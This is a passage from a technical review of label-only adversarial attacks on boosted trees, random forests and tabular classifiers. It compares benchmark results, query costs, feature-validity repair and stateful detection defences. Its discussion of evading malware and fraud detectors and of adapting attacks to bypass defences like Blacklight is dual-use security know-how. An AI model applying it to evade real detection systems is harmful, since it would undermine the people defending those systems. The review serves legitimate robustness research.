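For a developer, overestimating the standard model's robustness is the more dangerous error. A developer who wants a model to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel might accept this one because Sign-OPT's average is 0.195, even though a change of 0.014 is enough on average.

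Under ℓ1, Sign-OPT sometimes gets even the direction of the change wrong. These are averages over 50 test examples from Zhang and colleagues:

| Dataset | Sign-OPT, standard | Sign-OPT, robust | Exact, standard | Exact, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 35.4 | 23.8 | 0.568 | 1.78 |
| Web spam | 0.287 | 0.186 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| HIGGS | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

On all three datasets, the robust model is harder to fool, but Sign-OPT's results make it look easier. On the other six, Sign-OPT's results correctly show that the robust model is harder to fool, though not necessarily by how much.

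The same problem could affect comparisons between kinds of model. Sign-OPT's average ℓ2 distortion on MNIST was 1.09 for the neural network that Cheng and colleagues attacked and 1.20 for the boosted model, which would suggest that the trees are slightly more robust. But r* for the trees is 0.043, so a developer who chose between the two on Sign-OPT's figures could easily choose the more fragile one. (The network's own r* is unknown.)

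### Do the different sample sizes matter?

The MNIST averages for the standard and robust models come from samples of different sizes. The exact ℓ∞ average covers 50 images for the standard model and 1,000 for the robust one, and the attacks' averages cover 500 and 5,000 respectively.

This makes little difference on MNIST. In a separate table from Zhang and colleagues, the exact average for the robust model over 50 images is 0.278 instead of 0.270, which makes the increase 20-fold instead of 19-fold. LT-Attack's average over 500 images is 0.298 instead of 0.290.

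On ijcnn, a dataset with 22 features from a 2001 neural-network competition, the apparent effect of robust training depends on the sample. Over 500 examples, the exact ℓ∞ average is 0.031 for the standard model and 0.036 for the robust model, an increase of 16%. Over 1,000 examples, the robust model's average is 0.022. Comparing that with the standard model's average over 500 examples would make robust training appear to reduce robustness by almost a third. The examples in the smaller sample are presumably harder to attack than most.

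Anyone comparing a standard model with its robust version should therefore attack the same inputs on both. The main tables don't allow a reliable comparison on every dataset, although the MNIST result is far too large to be due to sampling.

### How fair was the comparison?

The unequal number of starting points clearly favours LT-Attack. Xiao and colleagues' BOSH cut OPT's average ℓ2 distortion by 39% on HIGGS and 24% on MNIST, which gives a rough idea of how much the number of starting points matters.

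If Sign-OPT gained as much on the 2020 models, its HIGGS average would fall from 0.015 to about 0.009. LT-Attack's average is 0.008 and r* is 0.007, so unequal starts could explain most of the gap on HIGGS. On MNIST, Sign-OPT's average would fall from 1.20 to about 0.91, which is still 21 times r*. The calculation is crude because it transfers a gain between different attacks and models, but it suggests that the large gap on MNIST has other causes.

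The paper also does not mention choosing Sign-OPT's starting direction from 100 random ones, as the attack's designers recommend. Without this step, the experiments would have tested a weaker version of the attack.

LT-Attack is Zhang and colleagues' own method, so they had a reason to tune it more carefully than the others. But Hsieh also co-wrote OPT and Sign-OPT, and Huan Zhang co-wrote OPT, so they knew this family of attacks well and had little reason to make it look bad. HSJA comes from a different group. The exact solver is a further safeguard, because it allows LT-Attack to be compared with r* as well as with the other attacks.

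The running times seem fair for a local test, because the attacks that query the model spent most of their time in XGBoost's fast batch prediction (57% to 73% on Fashion-MNIST). Even if those attacks' own code took no time, Sign-OPT would still need about 3.2 seconds per image under ℓ∞ and HSJA about 1.0 second, compared with 0.37 seconds for LT-Attack, so slow Python code doesn't explain LT-Attack's lead.

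The total number of queries matters for an attack on a remote service, but the 2020 comparison gives only the number per iteration. Cheng and colleagues reported about 30,000 queries for OPT on boosted trees. For HSJA, the comparison gives 100 to 632 queries per iteration, which matches 40 iterations of its standard schedule, or about 17,000 queries in total. HSJA completed them in 0.16 seconds on HIGGS. For Sign-OPT, the comparison gives 200 queries per iteration but no number of iterations, so the two attacks cannot be compared at equal query budgets.

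### Random forests

Zhang and colleagues also tested random forests, but only with Cube, LT-Attack and MILP. LT-Attack did even better on these than on boosted trees. Its average ℓ2 distortion was at most 7% above r* on all nine datasets and, after rounding, equalled r* on six.

The exact solver was also much faster on forests. On HIGGS under ℓ2, it took 6.7 seconds per example, compared with 13 minutes for the boosted model with the same number of trees. The forests tended to be slightly more robust, with a larger exact ℓ2 distance on seven of the nine datasets. MNIST was one of the exceptions, with a distance of 0.018 for the forest and 0.043 for the boosted model.

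It is hard to predict reliably how Sign-OPT and HSJA would perform on these forests. LT-Attack's small errors suggest that its search, which works one tree at a time, gets stuck at fewer local optima on a forest, but a label-only search could still get stuck where LT-Attack does not.

### A rerun in 2023

Lindqvist (2023), in *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, reran most of the same attacks while testing a new defence. The rerun used the same nine datasets and attack settings, but omitted RBA-Appr and added OPT. It used the same robust models but new standard models, trained with the same parameters. The averages cover only inputs that the model classifies correctly, and Lindqvist reports no running times.

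On the standard models, the label-only attacks mostly found much smaller ℓ∞ distortions than in 2020:

| Dataset | Sign-OPT, 2020 | Sign-OPT, 2023 | HSJA, 2020 | HSJA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 0.480 | 0.225 | 0.277 | 0.131 |
| MNIST | 0.195 | 0.085 | 0.117 | 0.022 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| Web spam | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Forest cover types | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
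| HIGGS | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

(HSJA's 2023 average for MNIST covers only 50 images.)

HSJA again found closer adversarial examples on the image and medical datasets, and Sign-OPT did on web spam and forest cover types. They tied on ijcnn, and the order reversed only on HIGGS, by a margin of 0.001. OPT did worse than both. Its average ℓ∞ distortion on MNIST was 0.169, twice Sign-OPT's, and its average ℓ2 distortion on web spam was 0.046, against 0.008 for Sign-OPT and 0.018 for HSJA.

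The lower distortions are harder to interpret. Retraining could have moved the standard models' boundaries, but the label-only attacks also improved on some of the robust models, which had not changed. On robust MNIST, Sign-OPT's average fell from 0.513 to 0.362 and HSJA's from 0.389 to 0.313, while LT-Attack's was 0.292, almost the same as in 2020. This would suggest that the 2020 figures understate what label-only attacks can do.

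However, both label-only attacks average 0.322 on the robust breast-cancer model, below the exact minimum of 0.401 from 2020, which is impossible if the figures refer to the same inputs. Lindqvist also measures an accuracy of 87.0% for this model, compared with the published 97.8%, though the test set has only 137 examples. The new standard HIGGS model has an accuracy of 48.6%, no better than guessing between two classes, compared with 76.0% for the original. These discrepancies make the rerun weak evidence of how far the attacks are from r*, though it is still decent evidence of how they rank.

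The exact solver also had problems in the rerun, where 69.3% of its supposed ℓ∞ adversarial examples on the standard model for 2s and 6s kept the original label. Lindqvist suggests that the solver has more trouble finding a solution when trees have more splits. Rounding error seems at least as likely a cause, because an exact solution lies just past a threshold and a tiny numerical error can move it back.

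A similar problem affects one of the main claims about the defence. Lindqvist trains a model on every input and its inverse, where a value a becomes 1 − a, and has it classify the inverse of each input it receives. Even without the inversion step, the model correctly classified 64% to 98% of the examples that MILP produced for it under ℓ∞, and many from LT-Attack and Cube failed too. Lindqvist concludes that the extra training data prevents these attacks from finding adversarial examples.

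But OPT, Sign-OPT and HSJA fooled the same model on every input, so adversarial examples existed and an exact solver should have found them. The more likely cause is a fault in the setup, such as a mismatch between the trees given to the white-box attacks and the model that returned the labels. Label-only attacks avoid this kind of error because they check their candidates on the model itself.

### HSJA against Square Attack in 2026

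Rajhans and Khawarev compared HSJA with Square Attack, which sees scores, on XGBoost models and random forests for four security datasets. The figures are again the model's average accuracy over a range of ℓ∞ budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Features | XGBoost, HSJA | XGBoost, Square | Forest, HSJA | Forest, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ToN-IoT | 10 | 0.516 | 0.460 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
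| UNSW-NB15 | 43 | 0.806 | 0.299 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| Phishing addresses | 48 | 0.653 | 0.362 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 83 | 0.894 | 0.438 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

Square Attack was stronger in all eight cases, even though HSJA had somewhat more queries. HSJA's run was still far shorter than its standard schedule, so these results are weak evidence of how well the full attack could perform.

With 10 features, HSJA came close to Square Attack on both models. Rajhans and Khawarev argue that the gap grows with the number of features, and they call the XGBoost gap of 0.456 on HIKARI-2021 the largest of the four. But their table lists a larger gap of 0.507 on UNSW-NB15, which has about half as many features. On the phishing forest, the two attacks are almost equal even with 48 features. The number of features may well matter, but four datasets that also differ in many other ways aren't enough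 to establish that.

The choice of attack also affects which model looks safer. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost looks much more robust than the forest under HSJA (0.894 against 0.619) but slightly less robust under Square Attack. The order also reverses on UNSW-NB15, but HSJA's two figures there differ by only 0.038, which could easily be chance with 120 test examples.

As a defence, Rajhans and Khawarev retrained the UNSW-NB15 forest with extra examples made by Square Attack. Its average accuracy rose by 0.156 under Square Attack but did not change under HSJA. The extra examples may have helped only against the attack that produced them. However, HSJA had barely lowered the original forest's accuracy, so there was little room for improvement.

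## Query budgets and feature constraints on tabular data

When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on boosted trees, the attacks could set each feature to any number between 0 and 1. Features in real tables can rarely vary this freely. Some columns hold whole numbers or categories, some depend on other columns, and some describe things nobody can change, such as a past default. An attack that ignores these constraints can return a row that could not exist, so its success rate is a poor measure of the model's robustness.

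### A record that cannot exist

Suppose a random forest of three trees decides on loans by majority vote. Tree 1 votes to approve if the column for a permanent contract is above 0.5, Tree 2 if the applicant has been in their job for more than 2 years, and Tree 3 if the monthly payment is at most 450. The contract type is one-hot encoded in two columns, so exactly one of them must be 1.

| Column | Original | Attack's result | After repair | A valid change |
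|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent contract | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 |
| Temporary contract | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years in job | 2 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Loan | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Months to repay | 24 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| Monthly payment | 500 | 500 | 500 | 444 |
| Decision | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |

A boundary search can easily stop at the record in the third column, because restoring either changed feature loses a tree's vote. But that record is invalid, because its temporary-contract column is 1 and its permanent-contract column is 0.5. A common repair rounds the integer columns and, within each categorical feature, sets the largest column to 1 and the others to 0. Here that restores the original record, so the forest refuses the loan again.

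Whether rounding undoes a change depends on the threshold. If Tree 2 had split at 2.5 years, the attacker would have stopped just above 2.5, which rounds to 3 and keeps the vote. Libraries often put thresholds midway between two values in the training data, so rounding is probably less of a problem for whole numbers than for categories. The contract reverts to temporary because no tree tests that column, so the attacker has no reason to lower it.

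Rounding also can't repair columns that depend on one another. The attacker could win Tree 3's vote by lowering the monthly payment to 450, but repaying 12,000 over 24 months comes to 500 a month even without interest, so the repayment period has to change too. Fixed columns are easier to handle because the attacker can leave them out of the search, and HSJA and Sign-OPT need fewer probes when there are fewer features.

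Another option is to repair every input before querying it. This gives the attacker a different step function, with steps between the valid values, and OPT, Sign-OPT and HSJA can all run on it. But they would still measure the distance to the unrepaired point. Moving from 2 years to 2.51 would count as a change of 0.51, although the repaired record changes by a full year.

### How much success survives repair

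In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how repair affects HSJA and the Boundary Attack. Their target was a network traffic classifier built with CatBoost, another boosted-tree library. It uses two numerical features (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). They attacked 1,000 test records, once with the attacks as designed and once with a repair at the end. The targeted attacks aimed to make the model classify a record as benign.

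| Attack | Any change of class, as designed | Any change of class, repaired | Benign, as designed | Benign, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 100% | 12.2% |
| HSJA | 81.8% | 42.9% | 100% | 48.3% |

Repair eliminated about half of HSJA's successes and more than four fifths of the Boundary Attack's. These failures don't show that the model is robust, because A2PM, a method that uses the distribution of the clean data and information about which columns are categorical, changed the class of 89.2% of the records. A2PM took 0.17 seconds, while HSJA took 196 and the Boundary Attack 422. Silva and colleagues ran the label-only attacks with default settings and reported running times but no query counts.

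Before repair, HSJA's records had values of up to 247,739 in the connection-state columns, which should hold only 0 or 1. This is probably because the attack started from noise with the same range for every column, which makes sense for pixels but not for a table that also contains byte counts. With values like these, repairing the records by picking the largest column is close to choosing a category at random. The repaired records include every connection state, even two that none of the 1,000 original records had. Some of HSJA's remaining success may therefore come from arbitrary changes of category, with little contribution from its boundary search.

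The test of realism is also fairly loose. The distance measure adds 2 for each changed category, and the typical distance was 2.0 for the repaired Boundary Attack and 4.0 for repaired HSJA, so HSJA usually changed both the protocol and the connection state. Such a record still passes, because the limit for a plausible record was about 4.03. Silva and colleagues check that each column has a permitted value but leave dependencies between features to future work, so a record could pass with a protocol and a connection state that never occur together.

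Their tool, AURORA, combines the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100 and gives invalid records very little weight. The model scores 13 against the strongest attacks in the set with repairs and A2PM. It scores 73 against the strongest unrepaired attacks, because the discount for invalid records cuts HSJA's 81.8% to 0.12%. A developer who ran only the unrepaired attacks would wrongly conclude that the model was robust. The 73 is also somewhat arbitrary, since it averages three measures and AURORA does not discount one of them, the loss of accuracy. Discounting that too would have brought the score close to 100.

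On malware data, repair can make an attack fail completely. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) ran the Boundary Attack, HSJA and ZOO on three datasets with 10,000 to 58,975 yes-or-no features, such as whether a program calls a particular function. An attacker can often add a feature without breaking the program, but can remove only some. After Rashid and Such rounded the results and reversed every forbidden change, none of the altered programs evaded detection. The target was a neural network, so this is indirect evidence about trees, but the repair works the same way for any model.

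### Budgets for unlike columns

A single perturbation limit also restricts some columns more than others. Rajhans and Khawarev allowed changes of up to 0.30 standard deviations per feature. A yes-or-no column coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so this limit allows a change of at most 0.15, while flipping the value requires a change of 1. Any valid adversarial example within the limit must therefore leave all yes-or-no columns unchanged.

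Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, set the limit in percentiles instead. If F(x) is the share of the training data at or below x, the attacker may move a feature within

$$\left[F^{-1}(F(x)-\varepsilon),\ F^{-1}(F(x)+\varepsilon)\right]$$

If an applicant has median savings, an attack with ε = 0.2 can change that value to anything between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The limit therefore adapts to each column's spread, but Castiglione and colleagues interpolate between observed values, so the attack can still put a fraction in a column of whole numbers.

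A perturbation limit of ε = 0.2 had very different effects on two random forests. On German Credit, random changes within this limit lowered accuracy only from 71.9% to 70.5%, while GenAttack, a black-box search that uses scores, lowered it to 42.9%. On a dataset of adult salaries, random changes lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 43.7%, and GenAttack lowered it to 7.6%. When random changes do this much damage, a high success rate for a label-only attack would not be very impressive, so benchmarks should include random changes as a baseline.

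### Label-only search on random forests

A label-only attacker can search over complete, valid records without estimating a gradient. In the loan example, the attacker could start from an approved applicant with a permanent contract, 5 years in the job and a payment of 400, then restore the original values one feature at a time. Restoring the 2 years in the job leaves two votes for approval, so the attacker accepts it. Restoring either the contract or the payment would lose the majority, so the attacker keeps those changes.

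Kazoom and colleagues built a more elaborate attack of this kind and tested it on random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost:

1. Rank the features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each one contributes to a prediction.
2. Draw random valid changes, mostly to highly ranked features, and widen the range until the label changes.
3. Run a binary search between the last record with the original label and the first with a different one.
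4. Move the changed features back towards their original values, one at a time, and keep a move only if the label stays wrong. Snap each value to a permitted one.

They allowed at most 10 iterations. These are their success rates, with the average number of iterations:

| Dataset | Random forest | Iterations | XGBoost | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 96.9% | 10 | 96.4% | 10 |
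| Credit card approval | 95.9% | 10 | 95.8% | 10 |
| Titanic passengers | 100% | 5.7 | 100% | 6.4 |
| Balance scale | 100% | 6.4 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 3.6 | 100% | 7.3 |

The forests were no harder to attack than XGBoost, despite averaging many independent trees. However, iterations and queries have to be counted separately, because Kazoom and colleagues' bound allows the last stage up to K·d queries, where K is the number of updates per feature and d is the number of features. One pass over the 54 features of the forest-cover data could therefore take 54 queries. The bound also excludes the further predictions a black-box attacker needs to estimate the SHAP values. Without query counts, the claim that the attack needs only a small number of queries is hard to check.

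The success rates also mean little without a measure of how far the attack changed each record, because an attacker who can change a record without limit can submit a genuine record of the other class and succeed every time. The results tables list neither this distortion nor how many of the final records were valid. Kazoom and colleagues say their attack enforces permitted ranges, whole numbers and business rules, but rules for individual columns are not enough for some of these datasets.

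The tic-tac-toe dataset, for example, contains the final boards of games in which X moves first, so X has either as many marks as O or one more. Replacing a single X with an O changes the difference by two and always produces an impossible board, even though each square still holds a permitted value.

On the balance-scale data, the model's changed prediction may even be correct. Each record gives a weight and a distance for both sides, and the class is whether the scale tips left, tips right or balances. A weight of 2 at distance 3 balances a weight of 3 at distance 2. If the attacker raises the first weight to 3, the scale tips to that side, so the prediction should change too. The dataset has 625 records, one for every combination of four whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it contains the correct label for any valid altered record. Checking the altered records against these labels would make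 the 100% success rate much more informative.

Kazoom and colleagues did not run HSJA, which they say needs careful adaptation for categorical features. Silva and colleagues report seconds and Kazoom and colleagues report iterations, so neither benchmark shows which attack finds the closest valid record for a given number of queries.

### Unequal query costs

Even an accurate query count can mislead, because some queries cost the attacker more than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider systems that look for bad inputs, such as malware or fraud. A query that the model labels as bad is "flagged" and may lead to a block or a closed account. They define the attacker's cost as

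$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the additional cost of a flagged one. The attacker starts with an input that the model flags, so every query that returns the original label is flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query in attacks on an image network, up to a median ℓ2 distortion of 10. The last column assumes that c₀ is 1 and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is 100:

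| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% | 507,231 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% | 388,855 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% | 155,673 |
| HSJA | 1,752 | 953 | 54% | 97,052 |

The attacks rank in the same order by cost as by number of queries, but the gaps between them differ. The Boundary Attack uses 1.6 times as many queries as Sign-OPT but costs 2.5 times as much, because most of its proposed moves fail. OPT uses 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack but costs only 1.3 times as much.

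About half of the queries in OPT, Sign-OPT and HSJA are flagged because these attacks test points close to the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues calculate that each flagged query therefore gives the attacker two bits of information. The flagged share could be much higher on a tree ensemble. At a corner where seven thresholds meet, about 99 of HSJA's first 100 probes would return the original label and be flagged. The attacker would get about 0.07 bits per flagged query, roughly a thirtieth of the two bits at a flat boundary. These attacks may therefore be considerably more conspicuous on tree ensembles than on image networks, and it would be useful to measure how many queries are flagged on real ensembles.

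Debenedetti and colleagues also designed variants that reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by making far more ordinary queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends this trade-off to any relative weighting of the two query types. The most efficient attack therefore depends on the system, and a benchmark should report both counts so readers can apply their own weights.

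Restrictions on inputs also raise the number of queries an attack needs. A commercial image filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested accepts only whole colour levels from 0 to 255, while the attacks normally take much finer steps. RayS needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32 levels on this filter, but 244 were enough to reach 8 levels on the research network, which accepts fractions. The two models differ in other ways, but Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding is the likely reason for the gap. Many tabular columns are far coarser, with only a handful of possible values.

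### Query limits

A query limit usually increases the attack's final distortion without preventing the attack, and the size of the increase depends on the model. In the OPT experiment on boosted trees, a limit of about 4,000 queries would have doubled the final distortion on HIGGS but increased it much less on MNIST.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that the number of iterations of MOEVA, a search attack for tabular data, mattered mainly for XGBoost, random forests and one dataset of web addresses. Query limits may therefore protect tree ensembles more than some other models. Debenedetti and colleagues stopped their attacks after 1,000 flagged queries per input because they considered larger budgets unrealistic against any monitored system.

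### Detecting similar queries

A defender can also detect an attack from the pattern of its queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a defence that stores past queries and takes action if a new one is too similar to them. HSJA is an obvious target for this defence because it sends each batch of probes to points very close together.

The best-known defence of this type, Blacklight, compares fingerprints of images and rejects queries that match earlier ones. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it detected 95% to 100% of the runs of competing label-only attacks but no runs of their own attack. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that Blacklight reduced the success of standard attacks to zero. They then adapted six attacks, including HSJA and the Boundary Attack,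 to evade four such defences. Success rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within query budgets they consider practical. A detection rate measured only against unmodified attacks is therefore weak evidence of security.

False alarms are another problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but almost identical. The problem can be worse for tabular data, since many tables have few distinct records. The balance-scale data allows only 625, so 626 valid queries must include an exact repeat, whoever sends them. Two loan applicants with similar jobs might differ in only one or two columns. A defender who tightens the similarity threshold to catch HSJA could therefore reject many honest customers.

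For this reason, a defence for tabular data probably needs more than a similarity test. MalProtect combines several signals, including the distance between queries, the features they share and how unusual they are compared with the training data. Rashid and Such report that it reduced the evasion rate of query attacks on Android and Windows malware detectors by more than 80% and outperformed earlier similarity-based defences. They also found that an attacker with full knowledge of MalProtect could not achieve significant evasion. This result is encouraging, but they designed both the defence and the attack on it. Blacklight's designers had also reported that it withstood attempts to disguise queries, but Feng and colleagues later showed that it did not.
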